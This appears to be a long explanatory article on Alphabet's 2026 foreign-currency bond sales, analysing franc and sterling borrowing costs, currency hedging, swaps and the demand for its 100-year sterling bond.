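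Alphabet said little about why it didn't raise the whole sum in dollars. On 3 March, the day the franc sale settled, its chief financial officer, Ashkenazi, spoke at a conference run by Morgan Stanley, which was forecasting $400 billion of hyperscaler borrowing. In the transcript (Alphabet, 2026), Ashkenazi and the bank's analyst discuss capital expenditure, chips, YouTube and self-driving cars, but neither mentions the bonds. Eight weeks later, on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi reported that long-term debt had reached $77.5 billion, two-thirds more than at the end of 2025, and no analyst asked about the increase.

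Alphabet gave its fullest explanation in June, when it was selling new shares and had to tell investors how it would pay for its plans. In Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), Ashkenazi said that Alphabet owed just over $100 billion "across six major currencies and markets". The company wanted "access to different funding sources", and Ashkenazi called its ability to raise money around the world "a strategic component of our long-term strategy", particularly given how much it planned to spend.

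This fits the supply argument but does not confirm it. Journalists, analysts and investors have pointed to limits on what funds can hold, the spread on a larger dollar sale, competition from other hyperscalers, and cheaper borrowing in pounds or francs. Ashkenazi gave none of these explanations. Ashkenazi's account is closer to Seminara's, in which Alphabet wants to be able to borrow in many places and would presumably accept a slightly higher cost on some bonds to keep that option.

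Ashkenazi was also describing a plan to combine debt in several currencies with operating cash flow and the new shares. By the third quarter, Alphabet was relying on all three. Its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That quarter, the company also sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock.

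## Is money borrowed in francs at 1% cheap?

The average coupon on Alphabet's franc bonds is 1.06%, against 4.80% on the dollar bonds it sold a day earlier, but very little of that gap is a guaranteed saving. Alphabet keeps its accounts in dollars and earns about half its revenue in the United States, but has to repay these bonds in francs. It can take the risk that francs will cost more in dollars by then, or pay a bank to remove that risk, which costs nearly as much as the lower interest saves.

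The averages also hide differences in maturity, so it is better to compare bonds that fall due at about the same time.

| Due | Dollar coupon | Sterling coupon | Franc coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.700% | 4.125% | 0.4270% |
| 2036 | 4.800% | none sold | 1.2525% |
| 2056 (dollars), 2058 (sterling) | 5.650% | 5.875% | none sold |

Borrowing in sterling cost Alphabet more than borrowing in dollars. Adjusted for the dollar notes' half-yearly interest payments, the gap was about 0.39 percentage points on the 2029 notes and about 0.15 points on the 30-year notes. Roughly half of the gap on the 2029 notes arose because British government bonds yielded more than American ones, and the rest because investors wanted a wider spread over the British bonds.

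Fees and discounts don't change the ranking. With these included, Alphabet puts the annual cost of its cheapest new dollar notes at 3.93%, still less than the cheapest sterling notes and far more than the cheapest franc notes.

### Why franc interest rates are so low

Swiss consumer prices rose by about 0.1% in the year to December 2025, compared with 2.7% in the United States and 3.4% in Britain. A lender who expects prices to stay flat can accept a much lower interest rate than one who expects the money to lose 3% of its buying power each year. Subtracting those inflation rates from the 2029 coupons leaves about 1.0% in dollars, 0.7% in sterling and 0.3% in francs, which shrinks the gap between dollars and francs from 3.3 points to less than one. This comparison is rough, because investors care about inflation over the next three years rather than the past year.

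The Swiss National Bank's policy rate, which guides short-term interest rates in francs, was 0% in February 2026. The US Federal Reserve's was 3.50% to 3.75% and the Bank of England's was 3.75%. The Swiss National Bank aims to keep inflation between zero and 2%, and a strong franc makes that harder by pushing down the price of imports. Low interest rates make francs less attractive to foreign investors, which helps slow the franc's rise.

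Investors buy francs when they are worried, despite the low interest rates. By February the franc was at its strongest against the dollar and the euro in more than a decade, Swissinfo reported. A borrower attracted by the low rate therefore takes on debt in a currency that tends to rise.

### If Alphabet leaves the debt in francs

Suppose Alphabet converts the francs into dollars, spends them and doesn't hedge against changes in the exchange rate. It then has to buy a relatively small amount of francs each year to pay the interest, and enough at maturity to repay the full principal. The higher the franc is against the dollar, the more dollars those francs cost.

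Debt at 3.7% grows by a factor of 1.037 each year, and debt at 0.427% by a factor of 1.00427. The 2029 franc notes therefore cost as much as the dollar notes if, over three years, the franc rises by

(1.037 ÷ 1.00427)³ − 1 ≈ 10%

For the 2036 notes, the rise that cancels the saving is

(1.048 ÷ 1.012525)¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 41%

Both are a little under 3.5% a year. A franc was worth about $1.29 in February 2026, so the break-even exchange rates are about $1.42 in 2029 and $1.82 in 2036.

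These figures assume that the franc rises steadily. If it jumped right after the sale and stayed there, every interest payment would cost more, and a rise of about 38% would cancel the ten-year saving. If it jumped just before repayment, Alphabet would already have had years of cheap interest, and the rise would have to be about 44% to cancel the saving.

The 2029 notes raised CHF 905 million, or about $1.17 billion. At February's exchange rate, Alphabet pays roughly $5 million a year in interest on them, compared with $43 million at 3.7%. That saves it about $115 million over three years, as long as the franc doesn't rise.

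The dollar lost 13% against the franc in 2025, according to Swissinfo, which means the franc rose about 15% against the dollar. Another year like that would add $175 million to the cost of repaying the 2029 notes, $60 million more than the interest saved. For the ten-year notes, the dollar would have to lose about 29% by 2036 before borrowing in francs cost Alphabet more than borrowing in dollars.

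Alphabet's old debt allows a rough test of how borrowing in francs instead of dollars would have worked out in the past. Its ten-year dollar bond of August 2016 yielded 2.23%, so an interest-free franc loan would have cost less unless the franc rose by more than about 25%. The franc rose by roughly 20% between then and June 2026. An interest-free loan would therefore have cost slightly less than the dollar bond, and one at about 0.4% would have cost the same. This covers only one decade, but the saving was much smaller than a coupon close to zero suggests.

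The idea behind this result, which economists call uncovered interest parity, is that currencies with low interest rates tend to rise by just enough to cancel the saving. In practice they often don't, at least for years at a time, and many investors borrow in low-rate currencies to buy assets in high-rate ones, a strategy called the "carry trade". Kamal Sharma, a currency strategist at Bank of America, described companies' borrowing in countries such as Switzerland and Japan as "another form of carry".

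Carry trades usually earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot at once. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro, and the franc jumped well over 10% within a day. Such jumps are likely to come at a bad time for a borrower, because investors buy francs when they are afraid. A financial panic that hurt Alphabet's advertising business could raise the dollar value of its franc debt in the same month.

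A company of Alphabet's size can bear the extra cost if the franc rises. A 1% rise against the dollar adds about $40 million to the dollar value of the full CHF 3.055 billion debt, nearly as much as a year's interest on it. A 10% rise would add $395 million, which is less than Alphabet's average daily operating profit in the first quarter of 2026.

So far, exchange rates have moved in Alphabet's favour. Alphabet valued the franc notes at $3.77 billion on 30 June, about $180 million less than in February, because the franc had slipped to $1.23. The pound had also fallen by about 3%. A fall of only about 1.2% over three years would make the 2029 sterling notes cost the same as the dollar notes, so at June's exchange rate they were cheaper too. These gains aren't final until Alphabet buys the currency to repay the bonds.

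### If Alphabet swaps the francs into dollars

A company that doesn't want to bet on the franc can use a cross-currency swap, a contract to exchange principal and interest in one currency for principal and interest in another. The table shows how such a swap would work for the 2029 notes, ignoring fees and assuming that the bank charges 3.7% interest on the dollars.

| When | Alphabet and its bondholders | Alphabet and the swap bank |
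|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alphabet receives CHF 905 million | Alphabet hands over the CHF 905 million and receives $1.17 billion |
| Each year | Alphabet pays CHF 3.9 million of interest | Alphabet receives CHF 3.9 million and pays $43 million |
| At maturity | Alphabet repays CHF 905 million | Alphabet returns $1.17 billion and receives CHF 905 million |

Alphabet swaps the francs for dollars, which leaves it with an ordinary dollar loan. The final exchange is at the original rate, so Alphabet is unaffected even if the franc has doubled or halved in value. But it now pays dollar interest, and whether the deal was worthwhile depends on the exact rate the bank charges.

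In theory, the bank charges enough to remove the whole advantage of low franc rates. This is covered interest parity, the rule that risk-free borrowing costs the same in every currency once exchange rates are locked in. For a one-year loan, the rule is

F = S × (1 + dollar rate) ÷ (1 + franc rate)

where S is the dollar price of a franc today and F is the price, agreed today, of a franc delivered in a year. With a dollar rate of 3.6%, a franc rate of zero and a franc at $1.29, F is about $1.336. Someone who borrows CHF 100 for nothing, converts it into $129 and agrees to buy the francs back at that price will pay $133.60. The free loan has cost 3.6%.

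If a bank offered to sell francs for delivery in a year at $1.31 each, traders could borrow CHF 100, convert it to $129 and lend that at 3.6%. A year later they could buy the francs to repay the loan for $131 and keep $2.60 without taking any risk. They would do this in huge amounts until the bank's price rose. Covered parity holds much more closely than uncovered parity because it depends only on prices that traders can lock in today, not on where exchange rates go.

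Covered interest parity doesn't hold perfectly, though, and the gap between it and actual swap prices is called the cross-currency basis. The gap was usually tiny before the 2008 financial crisis. Since then, banks have faced tighter limits on the size of their balance sheets, so they want a return for using some of that capacity on a swap, even one with almost no risk. The basis for the franc against the dollar has usually been negative, because more people want to swap francs into dollars than the other way round. Swiss insurers and pension funds do this to hedge their American investments. A foreign company that swaps its franc bonds into dollars adds to this demand, and a very large bond sale can make the price worse for the next borrower.

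### How to compare a swapped bond with a dollar bond

Traders measure the franc bond's spread, s, against the franc swap rate. In a standard swap, one side pays the dollar floating rate and the other pays the franc floating rate plus the basis, b. If b is −10 basis points, a company that hands francs to the bank receives 10 basis points less than the franc floating rate.

Alphabet has to pay its bondholders the franc rate plus s, but the standard swap brings in only the franc rate plus b. It is short by s − b each year and must pay the bank extra dollar interest to make up the difference. The cost in dollars, as a spread over the dollar swap rate, is therefore roughly

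dollar spread ≈ k × (s − b)

The factor k converts franc basis points into dollar basis points. It is greater than 1 because franc interest rates are lower, so a stream of yearly franc payments has a higher present value than an equal stream of dollar payments. At rates close to those in early 2026, k is about 1.07 over three years and 1.18 over ten. A negative b raises the cost, because subtracting it adds to the spread.

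These inputs for the ten-year notes are illustrative, not market quotes from the day of the sale. Suppose the ten-year franc swap rate was 0.55%, which puts the 1.2525% coupon about 70 basis points above it. Suppose also that the ten-year dollar swap rate was 40 basis points below the Treasury yield. Alphabet's ten-year dollar notes, at 63 basis points over Treasuries, then cost 103 basis points over the dollar swap rate. The ten-year franc notes totaled CHF 575 million, or about $743 million.

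| Assumed basis (b) | Swapped cost over the dollar swap rate | Compared with borrowing dollars directly | Difference per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 basis points | 20 lower | saves $1.5 million |
| −10 | 94 basis points | 9 lower | saves $0.7 million |
| −30 | 118 basis points | 15 higher | costs $1.1 million |

Alphabet appears to save 3.55 percentage points, or about $26 million a year, before the swap, but only $1.5 million a year after it, even in the most favourable line of the table. That saving is also sensitive to the franc swap rate. If the rate were 0.45% instead of 0.55%, the spread would be 80 basis points, and a basis of −10 would produce a small loss instead of a small saving.

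The franc sale could still make sense. Based on the earlier estimate of what a larger dollar sale would have cost, Alphabet could pay about 14 basis points more on foreign bonds than on dollar bonds before selling them left it worse off. Even the worst figure in the table is close to that limit.

Swap prices seem to have been favourable that winter. Swissinfo listed low swap costs, low interest rates and the wish for a wider range of lenders as reasons international companies were turning to francs. Swap costs matter more than the low Swiss interest rate to a company that hedges, because parity cancels the benefit of the low rate. Any remaining advantage has to come from a narrow franc spread or a basis close to zero.

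A real swap also has costs that the formula leaves out. The bank adds a profit margin, and one or both sides may have to post collateral as the exchange rate moves. If the bank failed, Alphabet would have to replace the swap, possibly on worse terms. These costs are harder to judge for the 25-year franc notes than for the three-year ones.

By the same reasoning, it is quite possible that Alphabet's long-term sterling bonds were cheaper than its long-term dollar bonds after hedging, despite their higher coupon. British and American interest rates were fairly close, so k is near 1, and a swap would remove most of the difference in government yields but leave the difference in spreads. At three years, the sterling spread was 18 basis points wider, which counts against sterling. But Alphabet paid only 60 basis points over gilts on its 32-year sterling notes, compared with 95 over Treasuries on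 its 40-year dollar notes. Some of that difference comes from the difference in maturity, and the gap between government yields and swap rates also differs between the two countries.

### Do borrowers really chase these differences?

A "reverse yankee" is a bond that a US company sells abroad in a foreign currency. Economists have long suspected that companies sell them partly to exploit price differences, but this is hard to prove, because a company with sales in Europe has a good reason to borrow euros whatever they cost.

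In *Foreign currency-denominated borrowing in the absence of operating incentives* (2007), Matthew McBrady and Michael Schill studied international bonds sold by governments and public agencies that had no foreign-currency income, so the need to match such income could not explain their choice of currency. These borrowers tended to choose currencies in which borrowing looked cheap, both with and without hedging. Hedged savings are close to free money if they are large enough to cover the costs. Unhedged savings depend on exchange rates, so the borrowers' choices suggest that even public borrowers were willing to bet that low-rate currencies would not rise enough to cancel the advantage.

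Gordon Liao's *Credit migration and covered interest rate parity* (2020) explains why hedged savings can last. Liao compared corporate bond spreads in seven major currencies from 2004 to 2016, adjusting for issuer, maturity and rating. The same company's spreads often differed between currencies, and the differences persisted. They also moved closely with the cross-currency basis. Where spreads were narrow, swapping the money back into dollars tended to be expensive.

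In Liao's explanation, borrowers create this link. If investors in one currency accept unusually narrow spreads, companies sell bonds in that currency and swap the proceeds into dollars. The new bonds push the spread up and the swaps push the basis down, until companies have little left to gain. Liao found that companies issued more in a currency when the combined cost of the bond and the swap was favourable, as one would expect if they were doing the arbitrage that banks no longer did.

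For Alphabet, this makes a small saving on the franc bonds plausible after hedging, but a large one unlikely, since other companies could see the same prices. A big, highly rated borrower is in a good position to capture any remaining saving, because it can sell bonds quickly in many markets and banks readily trade swaps with it. But the size of Alphabet's sale would have reduced the saving available.

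### Borrowing to match foreign assets

A company that owns assets in a foreign currency can also handle the exchange rate without betting on it or using a swap. It can borrow in that currency, so that when the exchange rate moves, the change in the value of its debt offsets the change in the value of its assets.

If a British subsidiary has £1 billion of net assets and the pound falls from $1.36 to $1.33, those assets lose $30 million when Alphabet converts them into dollars for its accounts. If Alphabet also owes £1 billion of bonds, the dollar value of that debt falls by $30 million, which cancels the loss. When the pound rises, the increase in the debt cancels the gain on the assets.

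Accountants call this a net investment hedge. A company has to formally designate the debt as a hedge. Otherwise, the exchange-rate gain or loss on the bonds goes into its quarterly profit, while the opposite change in the value of the subsidiary goes directly into shareholders' equity. Designation puts both in equity, so a move in the pound doesn't make profits swing.

Alphabet's accounts partly show how much it hedges in this way. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The last row is the total face value of its foreign exchange derivatives, such as currency forwards, options and swaps. The June total may include a few interest-rate contracts.

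| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency notes outstanding | 15.6 | 26.4 | 45.9 |
| Foreign-currency debt designated as a net investment hedge | 15.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Designated share | 99% | 74% | 52% |
| Foreign exchange derivatives | 94.1 | 89.4 | 93.4 |

At the end of 2025, all of Alphabet's foreign-currency notes were in euros, and it had designated nearly all of them as part of the hedge. It then sold $11.1 billion of sterling and franc notes but increased the designated amount by only $4.2 billion. By June, after further sales in other currencies, about $22 billion of foreign-currency notes were outside the hedge.

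Alphabet does not disclose which bonds it designated, but the totals narrow the possibilities. If it kept all its euro notes in the hedge, they made up about $15.1 billion of the March figure, after the euro's fall, leaving about $4.5 billion of new debt. The franc notes totaled only $3.8 billion, so the hedge must then have included at least $0.7 billion of the $7.3 billion in sterling notes, but not all of them.

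The gains on the hedge fit this estimate. In the first quarter, Alphabet recorded a gain of $440 million on its designated debt as the dollar rose. The euro notes account for about $320 million. The remaining $120 million is 2.7% of $4.5 billion, close to the fall in both the pound and the franc since February. Because the two currencies fell by similar amounts, the gain doesn't show how the $4.5 billion was split between them.

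Alphabet's income is more likely to offset debt in pounds than in francs. *Quantitative and Qualitative Disclosures About Market Risk*, in its 2025 annual report, lists the Australian dollar, British pound, Canadian dollar, euro and Japanese yen as its main currency exposures, but not the franc. Alphabet does business in Switzerland, but probably too little to match CHF 3.055 billion of debt. Google also employs thousands of people in Zurich and pays them in francs, so a stronger franc raises the dollar cost of both their pay and the debt.

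Alphabet would be hedging with pounds in any case. At the end of 2025 it used $14.2 billion of derivatives, on top of its euro bonds, to hedge its foreign subsidiaries. By June it used $11.5 billion. The debt it designated as a hedge rose by $8.4 billion over the same period, so bonds seem to have replaced some of the derivatives. Bonds can provide a hedge for longer than most derivatives, and a company that needs to borrow anyway gets the hedge with the loan.

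### What happened to the rest?

Alphabet could have swapped the undesignated bonds into dollars, but its accounts show little sign that it did so on a large scale. Swapping all $11.1 billion would have added about that much to the total face value of its derivatives, but that total fell by $4.7 billion in the first quarter. By June it was still slightly below its level at the end of 2025, although Alphabet owed $30 billion more in foreign-currency notes. Alphabet reports only totals, so expiring contracts could have offset new swaps, but a lot of contracts would have had to expire.

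Alphabet uses cross-currency swaps, but the ones it describes hedge its foreign subsidiaries. In such a hedge, the company usually receives dollar interest and pays foreign interest, the reverse of the swap on the franc notes. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's net investment derivatives brought in $125 million from the parts it leaves out of the formal hedge. Interest differences of this kind probably account for a large part of that amount.

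Alphabet may have covered some of the bonds with short-term currency forwards, which are agreements to buy a currency at a fixed price on a later date. It says it uses undesignated derivatives mainly to offset exchange-rate changes on cash, debts and similar items. In the first half of 2026, while the dollar was rising, it lost $781 million on undesignated foreign exchange derivatives. Forwards to buy foreign currency lose money when the dollar rises, while the dollar value of foreign debts falls. But Alphabet also owes large fines to the European Commission in euros, and forwards bought to cover those would also have lost money.

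Forwards would protect Alphabet from a rising franc, but it would lose the 1% interest rate. Under covered interest parity, a forward's price includes the difference between dollar and franc interest rates. A company that renews a one-year forward every year therefore pays roughly the dollar short-term rate, reset at each renewal, so the franc bond works much like a floating-rate dollar loan.

Or Alphabet may have left some of the currency exposure unhedged. It already had some before the February sales. It estimated in its annual report that a 10% adverse move in exchange rates would cost it $671 million on foreign-currency cash, debts and similar items, after counting its derivatives, up from $135 million a year earlier. Leaving the franc debt unhedged would add less than $400 million to that figure. If Alphabet was comfortable with its existing exposure, it might not worry much about the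 increase.

EconoTimes reported that Alphabet had issued $35.8 billion of foreign-currency notes in 2026 by the end of September, $4.0 billion more than by the end of June.

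## How did the sterling market take £5.5 billion, and who wanted a 100-year bond?

Alphabet's sterling bonds drew just under £30 billion of orders, the largest order book for any sterling sale apart from gilts, GlobalCapital reported. The £1 billion century bond drew £9.5 billion of those orders, according to City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*, and the other four tranches drew roughly £20 billion for the £4.5 billion on offer. Orders were therefore more than nine times the amount on offer for the century bond and about four and a half times for the others.

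National Grid, the British electricity and gas network company, set the previous record for a corporate bond sale in sterling when it raised £3 billion in 2016. Alphabet's first sterling sale was more than 80% larger.

£5.5 billion was a lot for the small sterling market to take in one day. Companies issue about £50 billion of bonds a year in the UK, according to Gerrard in the trade publication *Pensions Expert*, so Alphabet sold the equivalent of about 11% of a year's supply. The sale made it the fifth-largest investment-grade corporate borrower in the market. The $20 billion it had raised the day before was only about 1% of the investment-grade dollar bonds that UBS expected to be issued in 2026.

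Nick Hayes of the fund manager AXA IM told City AM that the £30 billion order book exceeded the total value of senior bonds that companies sold in sterling in 2025. (Senior bonds rank ahead of a company's other debts if it fails.) By his count, Alphabet's £5.5 billion sale equalled at least 18% of that total. The £50 billion figure is probably higher because it includes banks and riskier kinds of debt.

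Gerrard also cites the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which put trading in the whole UK debt market at about £5 trillion in 2024. Turnover counts the same bond every time it changes hands, so comparing £5.5 billion with that figure understates the relative size of Alphabet's sale.

### The day of the sale

Alphabet's sterling sale was expected to total £4.5 billion while the banks were still taking orders, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times (2026). Bids had by then reached £24 billion, including £5.75 billion for the century bond. By the end of the day, the sale had grown by £1 billion and the order book by almost £6 billion. Most of the new orders seem to have been for the century bond.

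The order book grew towards the end of the sale, when books often shrink as the spread tightens. That is a good sign for demand, though late bidders may have seen how large the book was and asked for more bonds. Bloomberg gave the final spreads for the century bond and the three-year notes but not the opening ones, so its report doesn't show how much Alphabet saved from the tightening. Cutting one basis point from all five tranches would have saved £550,000 a year.

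Gilt yields had jumped on the Monday, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was under pressure to resign, but this had little effect on the sale, according to 9fin. A jump in gilt yields need not deter buyers of a new corporate bond, because the bond's yield rises too and the borrower pays more interest. If gilt yields were 0.1 percentage points higher than they would have been in a calmer week, Alphabet will pay £5.5 million more in interest each year until the first notes fall due.

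Alphabet's sale did not noticeably disturb the gilt market. On Wednesday morning, yields were about 1.5 basis points lower at most maturities, and demand was solid when the government sold £300 million of gilts due in 2049, according to MNI's *GILTS*. The gilt sale was small, but it was of long bonds, which Alphabet's buyers might have stopped wanting.

Other companies may have felt the competition slightly more. Golden reported in *EU Credit Weekly* that European corporate bond spreads widened by about one basis point over the week. Relative to the amounts on sale, orders for new bonds were on average the smallest of the year so far. But technology shares were also falling that week, and most European corporate bonds are in euros, so there is little reason to attribute either to Alphabet.

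### Why British investors want long bonds

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income for life, usually based on their salary and years of service. Life insurers make a similar promise when they sell annuities. Both may have to pay people for another 40 or 50 years, and the amount they need today depends heavily on interest rates.

Suppose a scheme has to pay £1 million in 30 years. If it can earn 5% a year, it needs £231,400 now. If interest rates fall to 4%, its money will grow more slowly, so it needs £308,300, a third more, even though the payment it has promised is the same.

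| Interest rate | Money needed today | If the scheme holds £231,400 in cash | If it holds a bond that pays £1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £308,300 | £76,900 short | exactly enough |
| 5% | £231,400 | exactly enough | exactly enough |
| 6% | £174,100 | £57,300 left over | exactly enough |

The bond in the last column costs £231,400 when rates are 5%. Its price and the cost of the promise rise by the same amount if rates fall, and fall together if rates rise. As long as the borrower pays, the scheme will never have a shortfall, but it gives up the chance of a surplus.

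Most bonds pay interest every year, so they match a distant payment less closely. Investors compare the two using duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The promise in the table has a duration of about 29. Alphabet's 2058 notes have a duration of about 14, because buyers get much of their money back early as interest. A scheme would need roughly £2 of those notes to offset the interest-rate risk on each £1 of the promise.

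Many schemes filled this gap with derivatives and borrowed money. When gilt yields jumped in September 2022, the schemes had to find cash quickly to back those positions. Many sold gilts, which pushed yields higher still. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral.

The bonds also match pension promises imperfectly because many British pensions rise with prices, at least up to a cap, while Alphabet's coupons are fixed. A scheme can cover part of its promises with bonds like these, but it needs other assets, usually index-linked gilts, for the pensions that rise.

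Companies that borrow in sterling have long taken advantage of this demand. In *Sterling market resists efforts to pension it off*, a GlobalCapital article from several years ago, a NatWest banker calculated that 37% of corporate bonds sold in sterling since 2014 had maturities of 15 years or more, compared with 5% in euros. The share in Alphabet's sale was 64%.

### A shrinking group of pension schemes

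Pension schemes' demand for long bonds has weakened, mainly because most private employers closed their defined benefit schemes to new members years ago. The youngest people in a typical scheme are now around 50, Rob Skelton of the consultancy First Actuarial told Gerrard. As the remaining payments get closer each year, the scheme needs shorter bonds.

Higher interest rates have also reduced pension schemes' demand. They cut the present cost of pensions, as the table's last row shows, and improved the funding of schemes that had not fully matched their assets to their promises. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, describes pension demand for long gilts as "less automatic" than it was, because well-funded schemes have less need to buy more. Hedge funds have become more important in the gilt market, which helps other investors to trade but makes prices more sensitive to the cost of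 borrowing.

A well-funded scheme can also pay an insurer to take over its pensions, in a deal called a buyout. The insurer then needs assets to match the pension payments. Insurers tend to want more corporate bonds than pension schemes do, because the extra yield over gilts lets them charge less for the buyout. So buyouts may well have helped Alphabet, even though they remove pension schemes from the market.

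Gilts, meanwhile, are plentiful, and BlackRock expects net supply to stay high because the government is borrowing heavily and the Bank of England is reducing the holdings it built up in earlier crises. The government and the Bank have both tried to limit the supply of long gilts. The Debt Management Office, which sells gilts for the government, has moved towards shorter maturities. In September 2025 the Bank slowed its reduction from £100 billion a year to £70 billion and decided to sell fewer long gilts.

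Long bonds from strong companies are much scarcer, which GlobalCapital cited as a reason insurers wanted Alphabet's. An insurer that already owned as much National Grid or EDF debt as its limits allowed could now lend for 32 years to a company in a different industry, rated AA+ by S&P, one step below the top.

### Who would lend for 100 years?

The usual explanation, that pension schemes wanted the century bond, is only partly convincing. Skelton thought it "isn't a very good fit" for most of them, because they will have no one left to pay in 2126. The exceptions are schemes that still admit new members, such as those for local government workers.

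Barry Jones of Isio, another pensions consultancy, found Alphabet's shorter sterling bonds more interesting. Nobody can say much about Alphabet's finances in 2126, and without a gilt of the same length, buyers can't easily tell how much extra return they get for the risk. Jones thought some schemes might like the high coupon but expected few to rush to buy the 100-year bond, because most buy bonds they intend to keep.

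The mismatch matters less than the maturity date suggests, though. At a yield of 6.125%, the interest due in the first 12 years accounts for half of the bond's price, while all the payments after 2076, including the repayment of the loan, account for only about 5%. The century bond's duration is about 16, just two more than that of the 2058 notes. Its interest-rate risk is therefore not very different from that of an ordinary long bond, and its coupon is slightly higher.

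For the same reason, the bond isn't especially effective at matching payments due far in the future. To offset the interest-rate risk on the £1 million payment in the example, a scheme would need to buy about £405,000 of the bond, far more than the payment's present value of £231,400.

Bloomberg columnist Marcus Ashworth, in an article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), thought the likely buyers were final-salary pension schemes and reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Reinsurers take on longer commitments than most life insurers do, and Ashworth suggested that some may have asked for a bond like this before Alphabet offered it. Very long bonds can also reduce the capital that reinsurers have to hold under European insurance rules.

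Ashworth also argues that a fund can reach the duration it needs without buying bonds of 20 to 50 years, many of which are hard to sell. It can instead combine a few extremely long bonds with ten-year bonds that trade easily, an arrangement called a barbell. For example, a fund with half its money in ten-year gilts, with a duration of about 8, and half in Alphabet's century bond would have a duration of about 12, much like that of a 20-year gilt. The 2058 notes would work almost as well, however, so this can't be the whole reason investors ordered nine times as much of the century bond as Alphabet was selling.

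### Buying because the index will

Benchmarks gave some investors a reason to buy that had little to do with pensions or Alphabet's prospects. Many bond funds compare their returns with an index that weights each company by its outstanding debt. A company that sells £5.5 billion of bonds in a day becomes a large part of a sterling index almost at once. A manager who owns none of those bonds is then betting that they will do worse than the rest of the index.

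Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, expected the bonds' weight in the index to bring in buyers, according to Gulf Times. A City trader made the same argument in City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend?*, saying that "to some extent you need to own a portion of it".

The effect is strongest among very long bonds, because there is less other debt of that length. Tim Marklew of the consultancy LCP warned that Alphabet could make up so much of the funds tracking sterling bonds of 15 years or more that a fall in its bonds would distort the funds' returns. The 2058 notes and the century bond alone add £2.25 billion to that part of the market. A pension scheme that bought such a fund to spread its risk could end up with noticeable exposure to Alphabet.

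Marklew also expected a small effect on company accounts. Employers calculate the present cost of their pension promises using the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, and until February they had to guess what such a company would pay to borrow for 100 years. Alphabet's bond probably raised the rate they use slightly, which makes the promises look cheaper. If it added 0.05 percentage points, the £1 million payment in the example would appear to cost about £3,300 less, although the retired worker would receive the same amount.

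### Century bonds before Alphabet

Borrowers have sold only about 360 bonds of 100 years or longer in the past four decades, according to S&P figures in City AM. The busiest year was 1997, with about 40. Ford, Chrysler and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb were among the American companies that sold them in the 1990s.

Technology companies also sold century bonds. IBM raised $500 million in 1996 and Motorola raised $300 million in 1997. Bloomberg calls Motorola's the last century bond from a technology company before Alphabet's, but City AM suggests the last was Rockwell Automation's. Rockwell, which makes industrial control systems and software, sold $200 million of bonds in 1998 that fall due in 2098. Either way, no technology company had sold a century bond for more than 27 years before Alphabet did.

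Later sellers of 100-year bonds were mostly governments, universities and owners of infrastructure, which seem more likely to last a century. They included Mexico, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the railway companies Canadian Pacific and Norfolk Southern. Austria borrowed €3.5 billion for 100 years in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia followed in 2019 and had sold four 100-year bonds by 2022.

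Only three issuers outside government had sold 100-year sterling bonds before Alphabet: the French energy company EDF in 2014, the University of Oxford in 2017 and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, in 2018. *Google to join exclusive club giving long-term backing to UK economy* (O'Donnell, 2026) confirms the dates for Oxford and Wellcome. *Alphabet plans tech's first 100-year bond* (Bloomberg, in The Financial Gazette, 2026) mistakenly dates all three bonds to 2021. Investors had received the first two very well and still wanted more when Wellcome sold its bond, according to GlobalCapital's *Wellcome looks to next century with latest long sterling deal*.

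Those investors have mostly done badly. By February 2026, dealers quoted the Wellcome bond at 44.6% of face value and Austria's 2017 bond at 58.60%. Another Austrian bond, first sold in 2020 with a 0.85% coupon, was below 30%. None of these borrowers had missed a payment. The prices fell because interest rates had risen, and hardly anyone will pay full price for a 0.85% coupon when new bonds pay 3% or more.

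Alphabet's bond is less sensitive to rising yields than Austria's because its coupon is much higher. Austria's 0.85% bond had a duration of more than 60 when it was new, about four times that of Alphabet's. A one-point rise in yields would still hurt holders of Alphabet's bond. The bond had lost more than 7% of its value by July, according to Lyon (2026) in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*.

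### The case against buying one

Alex Ralph, who helps run a bond fund at Nedgroup Investments, told Bloomberg, "I could not justify taking such a long maturity bond in most companies." Ralph thought it especially hard to justify for a company whose business keeps changing, and added that 100-year bonds tend to appear at the top of a market.

The first objection is that Alphabet may not survive long enough to repay the bond. Google was 27 years old at the time of the sale, and GlobalCapital quotes an estimate by the accounting firm EY that the average company in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, lasts 15 years. That estimate probably overstates the danger, because many companies disappear when another company buys them, and the buyer normally becomes responsible for their debts. Motorola has broken up since selling its century bond, but about half of the bond is still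 outstanding. The retailer J.C. Penney is a better warning, since it filed for bankruptcy in 2020, 23 years after selling a century bond.

Suppose that Alphabet similarly pays interest on its bond for 23 years, then fails and pays its bondholders nothing more. A buyer who paid full price would have received about £141 in interest for each £100 invested, a return of about 3.1% a year. The buyer would have recovered more than the original investment, but a long gilt bought on the same day would have returned around 5% a year.

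Traders also cited the bond's payback period in its favour. Arthur Brunner of ICF Bank said the coupons would return the purchase price after 16 years, Deutsche Börse (2026) reported, and Ashworth put it at just under 17. Sixteen coupons do add up to 98% of face value, but a pound received in 2042 is worth less than a pound today. Discounted at the bond's own yield, those coupons are worth only about 61% of the price, so a buyer depends on Alphabet for much longer than the payback period implies.

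Ralph's argument about market tops is harder to test. The record year for century bonds was 1997, but the dotcom boom lasted until March 2000, and the Nasdaq more than tripled in between. Anyone who sold technology shares because of Motorola's bond would have sold much too early. There have also been an average of nine century bond sales a year, so it is easy to find one shortly before almost any downturn.

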